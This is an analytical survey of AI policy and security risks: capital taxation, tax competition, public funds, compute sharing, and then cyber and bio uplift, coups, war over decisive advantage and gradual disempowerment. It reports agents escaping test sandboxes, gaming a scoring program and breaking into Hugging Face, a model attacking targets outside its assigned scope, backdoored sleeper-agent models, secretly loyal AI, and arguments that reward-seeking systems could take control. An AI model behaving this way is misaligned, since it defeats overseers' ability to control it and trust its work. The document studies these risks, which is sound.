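Economists disagree about which taxes could spread the gains from AI. In *The future of tax policy*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) argue that governments now funded mostly by taxes on pay should rely more on taxing consumption. They would also tax economic rents, which are returns above the minimum needed to attract investment, such as monopoly profits. They oppose taxing AI chips and data centres for now, comparing this to taxing steel during the industrial revolution. Korinek has an unpaid seat on an advisory council at Anthropic, but Anthropic had no say in the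 article. Growiec and colleagues favour taxes on capital itself. They expect a tax on the use of AI models to eventually raise little, because the income will have moved to whoever owns the hardware.

The two positions apply to different stages. Taxes on consumption and rents do little damage while workers still need companies to invest, but taxes on capital become necessary once labour earns almost nothing. Korinek and Lockwood allow for a similar shift, since they would consider taxing the resources that AI firms accumulate if those firms came to run themselves.

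*Capital Taxation in the Middle of History* (Hemel, 2024) starts from a well-known theorem that the best tax on capital is zero before anyone has decided how much to save. Once people have finished saving, a tax can no longer discourage them, so governments are tempted to promise low rates and raise them later, and investors can foresee this. A rule fixed in advance would help. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) proposes a surcharge on large firms' concentrated AI profits that would take effect only when signs such as a falling labour share appeared. The revenue would pay for rebates to workers exposed to automation.

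The main objection to any tax on capital is that capital can leave. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal amounts in two countries, one of which raises its tax. If returns are 5% a year and all new investment goes to the other country, that country will have twice as much of the investor's capital as the first after about a decade. If returns are 100%, it takes a year. Fast growth would therefore make tax competition fiercer when the revenue mattered most, and a tax haven might soon be too rich and powerful for other countries to punish. Taxing large inheritances might discourage saving less than other capital taxes would, since people seem to care less about what they leave behind than about what they will spend, but inherited capital can move abroad too.

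Public funds avoid part of this problem because the state owns shares and does not have to tax them. Korinek and Lockwood also value these funds as a hedge against uncertainty about AI. Growiec and colleagues would give every citizen a personal stake, which they call universal basic capital. People could not sell their stakes, because those short of money would otherwise sell to the rich and ownership would concentrate again. A basic income funded by a capital tax could produce the same incomes, but the owners would keep their capital and have a reason to lobby for smaller payments.

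The main objection is that a fund's success depends on the government that controls it. Norway's works because the country was already well governed. A government that lived off its shares in AI companies would also have a reason to enforce safety rules against them less strictly. Personal stakes help guard against bad government, because a politician who raids them takes something from every voter, but they do little to remove the incentive for weak enforcement. Poor countries also lack the savings to buy shares in the companies worth owning, which are mostly foreign.

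Sharing computing power is the cheapest remedy, but also the most limited. India's government rents AI chips to researchers and start-ups for less than a dollar an hour, and richer countries could also rent or lend computing time to poorer ones. This would help people build models in languages that big companies neglect. But the lender would still own the computers, keep the profit from their other uses and be able to withdraw access in a dispute. Donating the hardware would solve these problems only briefly, because AI chips lose about 30% of their value a year. After three years, a donated data centre would be worth about a third of its original price, and the country would still have to supply the electricity to run it.

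## Security, conflict and the seizure of power

Writers use "security risk" for at least five different dangers:

1. Attackers who use AI could do more damage than defenders can prevent.
2. AI systems could act against the people who run them.
3. States could go to war because one of them seems about to gain control of the most powerful AI.
4. A small group could use AI to seize a government.
5. People could slowly lose influence over economies and governments that no longer need them, without anyone attacking anybody.

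A remedy for one danger can make another worse. If a company keeps a powerful model from the public, terrorists can't use it, but the few people with access gain an advantage over everyone else that would help them carry out a coup.

### Attacks that outpace defences

The offence-defence balance is the cost of a successful attack compared with the cost of preventing it. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that war is more likely when attacking is easier than defending, and when states cannot tell preparations for attack from preparations for defence. AI blurs that distinction because a model that can find a software flaw for a developer to fix can also find it for an attacker to exploit.

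Giving attackers and defenders the same AI tools can still favour one side. Suppose a hospital's network has 20 possible ways in, and an intruder needs only one. If the defenders have a 95% chance of closing each one, the chance that at least one stays open is 64%. At 99% it falls to 18%, and at 99.9% to 2%. AI that checks software very thoroughly could therefore favour defenders in the end, since attackers with the same AI would find few flaws left. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe described in 2019 how, in some kinds of conflict, extra investment by both sides helps the attacker at first and the defender later. The most dangerous period would come when AI finds flaws faster than hospitals and power companies can install the repairs.

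In biology, the main worry is that AI could greatly increase the number of people able to make a dangerous virus. Suppose one person in a million would use this skill for mass murder. If 10,000 people have the skill, probably none of them would, but if 10 million have it, about ten would.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI gives beginners these skills. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, spent eight weeks on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared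 with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

AI did help with parts of the work. People who had it got further at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked, and 69% of them grew cells successfully, compared with 55% of those without it. But the models often suggested the wrong genetic sequences and materials, and both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource.

Too few people finished for the trial to rule out a large effect. The 95% range for the ratio of the two success rates is 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have done anything from cutting the success rate by about three quarters to multiplying it by about 2.6. The trial also tested only beginners, using models that are now more than a year old.

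In June 2026 Anthropic reported that, without safeguards, its much newer Mythos 5 model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that it had not reached the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. This is compatible with the trial, because an experienced team already has the practical skills that the beginners lacked. However, Anthropic was judging its own product, and nobody seems to have published a similar trial with 2026 models. Researchers observed modest help for beginners in 2025, but the case that AI now gives dangerous help to experts rests on tests and judgements by the developers.

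The evidence on cyberattacks is stronger. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in December 2025 that the best models completed about half of its apprentice-level hacking tasks, up from about a tenth in early 2024. In September 2026 OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical", the highest cyber level on its own scale, about seven months after its first model rated one level lower. It gave only a small group of testers access to the model's full hacking abilities.

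Attackers already use AI. In November 2025 Anthropic said that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used Claude to try to break into about 30 organisations and had succeeded in a few cases. It estimated that AI did 80–90% of the work, though Claude's output sometimes included false findings.

In a May 2026 article reproduced in DebateUS's *AI Daily*, economists at the International Monetary Fund warn that extreme losses from cyberattacks could leave financial firms short of funds, raise doubts about their solvency and disrupt wider markets. No AI-enabled attack has yet done this. Whether one could do so depends on what the models can do and how quickly banks repair their systems.

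AISI also tested an early version of GPT-6 Astra in a simulation, with OpenAI's cyber filters off. In 29.2% of runs, the model attacked software suppliers outside the targets it had been given, The Next Web reported in September 2026. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs.

### AI systems that act against their operators

The best-documented real case is from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped their isolated security tests and broke into the systems of Hugging Face and others. OpenAI said an unreleased research model was mainly responsible, and that the company had been running the models with reduced safeguards.

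Early accounts made this sound like ordinary cheating. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the models had been searching Hugging Face for the answers to their test. A company employee said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved fairly cautiously.

The independent investigation by Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found a more elaborate effort. They worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). In his summary, Greenblatt (2026) said that within four hours the agents had a cheat that worked throughout the test. They then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept the cheated results. About 700 of the 1,200 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. The investigators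 concluded that the attack's main purpose seemed to be learning how the scoring worked, and that stealing answers was secondary.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs that its models were breaking out of test environments. METR had recorded dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR wants companies to log all such incidents and let independent researchers examine the worst.

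None of these cases shows that agents would try to take control of a country. One of the investigators called the Hugging Face attack a major warning shot that might be the last (Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*). Christiano had said in October that this and similar incidents caused only "very small-scale harms" (BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”*).

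#### Christiano's argument

Christiano argues in several steps that AI systems could soon take control.

He thinks AI did more for mathematics in October 2026 than the previous decade had, and that machine learning is similar enough for the same to happen there. He grants that machine learning is messier and needs more computing power (BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026)). He also relies on Anthropic data, which METR staff checked inside the company, suggesting that the pace of AI progress has roughly doubled over the past 6 to 12 months. This evidence is new, since Anthropic had reported no sustained doubling in September, but METR could not publish the private data behind it.

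Training can give a model a motive to seize control. Companies train models by rewarding high scores, and a model that cannot score well honestly can sometimes do so by controlling the person or program that gives the score. The Hugging Face agents tried something like this with a scoring program. A far more capable system facing a harder task might take over the company's computers to secure its score, then resist anyone who tried to take them back.

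People might be unable to stop AI systems from seizing power. Christiano thinks that within about four years there could be billions of AI systems that outperform the best humans and think much faster. They could hack, manipulate people, design weapons and take control of robots. Developers would struggle to notice the problem, because they would need AI to check work that people could no longer follow. Pausing would also be difficult, because another country might steal the model and continue developing it.

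A few days after his lectures, Christiano said that the risk over the next year looked more like 10% than 1%, and estimated a chance of about one in three that superintelligence arrives within a year if development does not slow (Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*). Two months earlier, he had estimated a 4% chance of a catastrophic loss of control within one year and a 15% chance within three, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026). The questions differ slightly, but his estimate for the coming year seems to have more than doubled.

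#### What sceptics reply

The step from a local break-in to control of the world is the hardest to accept. Zvi Mowshowitz, who largely agrees with Christiano, writes in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that many people probably doubt it. He also lists ways the scenario could end much better. A system that had secured its score might have no further use for power, or might avoid a takeover because it was risky. People might also notice the problem while they could still reverse it.

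Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to transform society over decades, distinguish a system's abilities from the power people give it. They would contain AI with familiar methods, such as limiting what each program can reach and keeping a person responsible for important actions. They also expect a badly designed system to fail in minor uses before anyone trusts it with major ones. The Hugging Face incident supports both sides of this dispute. OpenAI had neglected familiar precautions, and better ones might have stopped the attack. But OpenAI is a leading company and knew the test was dangerous, so it is hard to be confident that others would do better.

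Other doubts concern timing and incentives. In thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz puts the chance of fully automated AI research in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and worries that some people now expect superintelligence that year. Infobae cites Gizmodo's point that urgency helps AI safety groups raise money, although Gizmodo thought it cynical to stop at that explanation. The fundraising motive does not explain the behaviour of OpenAI's agents, which OpenAI itself disclosed.

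Researchers have observed the cheating, the coordination and some of the acceleration. The claim that these could lead to a lasting takeover rests on argument, and Christiano says his probabilities are personal judgements.

### War over a decisive advantage

A decisive advantage is a lead large enough for one state or group to impose its will on the others. An intelligence explosion might create one by making a short head start matter more. If AI's abilities double every six months, a country six months ahead has AI twice as capable as its rival's. If the doubling time falls to one month, the same six-month lead makes its AI 64 times as capable.

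Better AI does not automatically give a country power over others. Only the United States had nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, yet it could not dictate terms to the Soviet Union. To dominate a nuclear power today, a state would probably need to be able to stop that country's missiles, including those on submarines. AI might help design such a defence, but the state would still have to build it and trust it to work the first time.

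The mere prospect of a rival gaining a decisive advantage could cause a war. Suppose a government values its present position at 100 and life under a dominant rival at 0, and expects that attacking now would leave it at 60. If the rival has a probability p of gaining a decisive advantage, waiting is worth 100 × (1 − p), so attacking looks better once p exceeds 40%. The decision depends only on what the government believes, so it could attack a rival that is not close to such a lead. The rival's promises would not help much, since nothing could hold it to them after it had won. Von Neumann, whose remark introduced the word "singularity", reportedly favoured attacking the Soviet Union before it could build up a nuclear arsenal.

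#### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes keeping the peace through Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a form of deterrence named after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Under this proposal, any state that made a bid for sole control of advanced AI would expect its rivals to sabotage the project, so no state would try. The paper was written by Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI.

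*Superintelligence Strategy* expects that a state trying to stop a rival's AI project would start with spying and secret cyberattacks on the training of a model, then move to open cyberattacks, and as a last resort bomb power plants or data centres. It argues that states can already threaten each other in this way, because data centres are easier to damage than to protect. To make the situation more stable, it recommends that governments state in advance what would provoke each response and build data centres far from cities.

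Critics, including Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney in their 2025 essay *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work*, think the comparison with nuclear weapons fails. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the RAND Corporation raised similar doubts. A nuclear attack is obvious, but nobody outside a company may know that its AI has started to improve quickly. An intelligence explosion driven by software might not require any new buildings that satellites could photograph. Sabotage might also only delay a project, because a developer can keep copies of its model in several places. And a state that expects an attack has a reason to hide or speed up its project, which makes its rivals more nervous.

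States might well attack a rival's data centres to slow its AI progress, since they have attacked programmes they feared before, as Israel did when it bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981. The proposal to use the threat of such attacks as a deterrent is less convincing, because deterrence requires both sides to agree on which actions would bring an attack, and no government has said publicly how much progress would be too much.

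Christiano worries about the theft of AI models. If companies cannot protect their models, a decisive advantage is less likely, because the rival would soon have the same AI. But neither side could then slow down without falling behind, so he wants the leading companies to pause improvements to their algorithms until they can keep them secret.

#### The talks between the United States and China

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The Trump administration now calls AI "super intelligence". Before the November talks in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the aims were to prevent misunderstandings, share ways of testing advanced models, keep human judgement in control, and set up a direct channel for reporting serious incidents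 (Mint, *Trump's Treasury Secretary*).

Presidents Trump and Xi met there on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that no major military operation should start without a person involved. Neither government put this in a written statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Chinese state media said only that Xi wanted the two countries to "ensure that AI remains under human control", as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). In 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi made a narrower commitment that people would control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

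The new understanding is useful because it addresses one way a war could start by accident. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that China's army wants AI to act faster than its opponents. He thinks that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on AI recommendations. A person with two minutes to approve a recommendation may not really be making the decision. Liao added that there are still no concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or prolong a war.

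The agreement does little about the race. Trump said afterwards that "whoever wins SI wins", according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*. That belief could make a rival consider attacking first. Bessent insisted that the United States must stay ahead, and the government tightened limits on Chinese access to advanced chips three days before the summit, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Bessent also claimed that any attack using AI comes from Chinese models, but the Hugging Face attack came from American ones, and Anthropic's report described Chinese hackers using Claude.

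The rivalry, the chip limits and the talks have been observed. No state has attacked another to stop its AI research, and the argument that one might relies on reasoning about incentives and comparisons with nuclear weapons.

### Where quantum decryption fits

The first state with a quantum computer able to break encryption would gain a secret intelligence advantage, but this would fall far short of control of the world. Similarly, Britain's codebreakers at Bletchley Park read many German messages during the Second World War, yet the Allies still needed armies and factories to win. The Allies also had to limit how they used this intelligence so that Germany would not change its codes.

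A quantum codebreaker would face the same limits, along with a shortage of machine time. Its owner could read chosen diplomatic messages, including stored ones, and perhaps forge a few software updates, but each visible use would push other countries to replace their encryption faster. Rivals can adopt post-quantum encryption, which is much safer than bombing the machine, but they cannot install a defence against another country's superhuman AI. Quantum decryption is therefore much less likely than superhuman AI to provoke a war. The weaknesses that AI companies reported in December 2026 suggest that AI might provide a similar intelligence advantage without a quantum computer.

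States have certainly exploited broken codes before, but how much a government would gain from a quantum codebreaker now is a guess.

### A coup with few accomplices

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI would remove an obstacle to seizing power. Rulers have always needed many people to fight, govern and keep the economy running, and those people can refuse. In August 1991, for example, members of an elite Soviet unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed.

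Suppose a plot needs 500 people and each has a 1% chance of refusing or revealing it. The chance that none of them does is 0.7%. If AI did most of the work and the plot needed only ten people, the chance would be 90%. This calculation exaggerates the difference, because people copy one another and a coup can survive some refusals, but it shows why the number of people a plot needs matters.

The three authors describe three routes to a coup:

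- *Open loyalty.* A head of government replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey one person.
- *Secret loyalty.* Someone at an AI company trains a model to serve them without telling anyone. Governments and armies then adopt the model, and later versions inherit the loyalty.
- *Exclusive access.* A few people have AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion, hacking or designing weapons.

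There is some evidence that it is technically possible to give an AI model a secret loyalty. In 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Hiding such a trait from determined inspectors may be harder than creating it. In 2025, Anthropic gave a model a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's inner workings or training data succeeded.

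The argument that AI could help a small group seize power has several weak points. Seizing a capital still takes people or robots on the streets, and armies are likely to adopt autonomous systems gradually, which gives courts and legislatures time to object. The group would also need better AI than everyone else, or the police, the opposition and other countries could use similar systems against it. The political scientist Naunihal Singh has argued that coups often succeed when plotters convince other soldiers that they have already won, which does not require many committed supporters. If he is right, a shortage of accomplices matters less than Davidson et al. suppose. AI might then help more with staying in power than with taking it, because a ruler with obedient machines would not have to worry about mutiny.

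No group has carried out a coup of this kind, but armies have begun to automate. Frudd reports that Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War, announced plans in September for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones. Two bills by Senator Mark Kelly would protect human accountability and skills in the armed forces, but Congress has not passed them. It would help to decide now which orders an autonomous weapon must refuse, because an AI system will not have a human soldier's duty to disobey plainly illegal orders unless somebody builds it in.

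*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends spreading data centres and chip production across democratic countries and keeping advanced AI available to many parties. Davidson and colleagues also recommend that developers train their systems to refuse to help with coups and let outsiders inspect them for hidden loyalties. Wider access, however, makes it harder to keep dangerous abilities away from criminals. A sensible compromise is to give the most powerful systems to several bodies that can check one another, such as the courts, the legislature and allied governments, and to withhold the most dangerous functions from the public. OpenAI's limited release of Astra's hacking abilities protects against criminals, but it protects against a coup only if the testers include people independent of both the company and the president.

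### Losing influence without a fight

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and five colleagues, argues that people could also lose control without a plot or a war, even if every AI system does what its owner asks. According to the paper, economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on human participation. Companies need workers and customers, states need taxpayers and soldiers, and films and newspapers need people to make them. If AI takes over these roles, companies, states and cultures have less reason to serve people.

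Suppose a city council asks AI to draft its budget, and the staff check every line. The drafts are good, so the council keeps fewer staff and checks less. Neighbouring cities do the same and cut taxes, and any council that insists on doing the work by hand looks wasteful. After ten years, nobody at the council can write a budget or spot a bad one. The council has lost control of its budget through a series of reasonable decisions, without ever voting to give it up.

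Kulveit and his colleagues argue that losses of human influence in one area would speed up losses in others. Companies that earn most of the money could pay for lobbying and media, which would shape the laws that might have restrained them. Drago and Laine describe a similar problem for governments that stop relying on taxes on wages. Grey and Segerie call such dangers systemic because they come from how AI fits into society and can arise even if no single system behaves badly.

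One good objection is that AI systems that really served their users could warn people that they were losing influence and help them organise against it. Kulveit and his colleagues could reply that a warning does not solve the problem if each city or company still loses by acting alone. Another good objection is that people who keep the vote and own property can direct an economy without working in it, as many pensioners do. This depends on the vote still having force, so the coup argument might also apply to a government that needed neither workers nor soldiers.

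A deeper difficulty is telling harmful loss of influence from useful delegation. Airline passengers are not disempowered by letting a pilot fly the plane, because they chose the journey and a regulator can ground the airline. The better test is whether people can still take the work back or change its aims. By that test the council has lost important influence, even if its budgets are better than before.

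Researchers have observed some loss of skill among doctors who use AI. In a 2025 study of four Polish clinics, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues found that doctors who had begun using AI to find growths in the bowel detected them in 22% of patients when working without it, compared with 28% before AI arrived. The clinics had also become busier, which may explain part of the fall, and a decline in one medical skill is weak evidence that AI would erode democracy. The wider argument is a forecast, and it is hard to test because every early stage would look like ordinary progress.

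Alexandr Wang, who helped write the deterrence proposal, now has a similar fear. He is chief AI officer at Meta, one of the companies building advanced AI. On 22 November 2026 he wrote that people "should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", according to VOA. He found it hard to imagine people keeping control over AI a thousand times more capable than they are, and said researchers would have to change course to avoid losing control.
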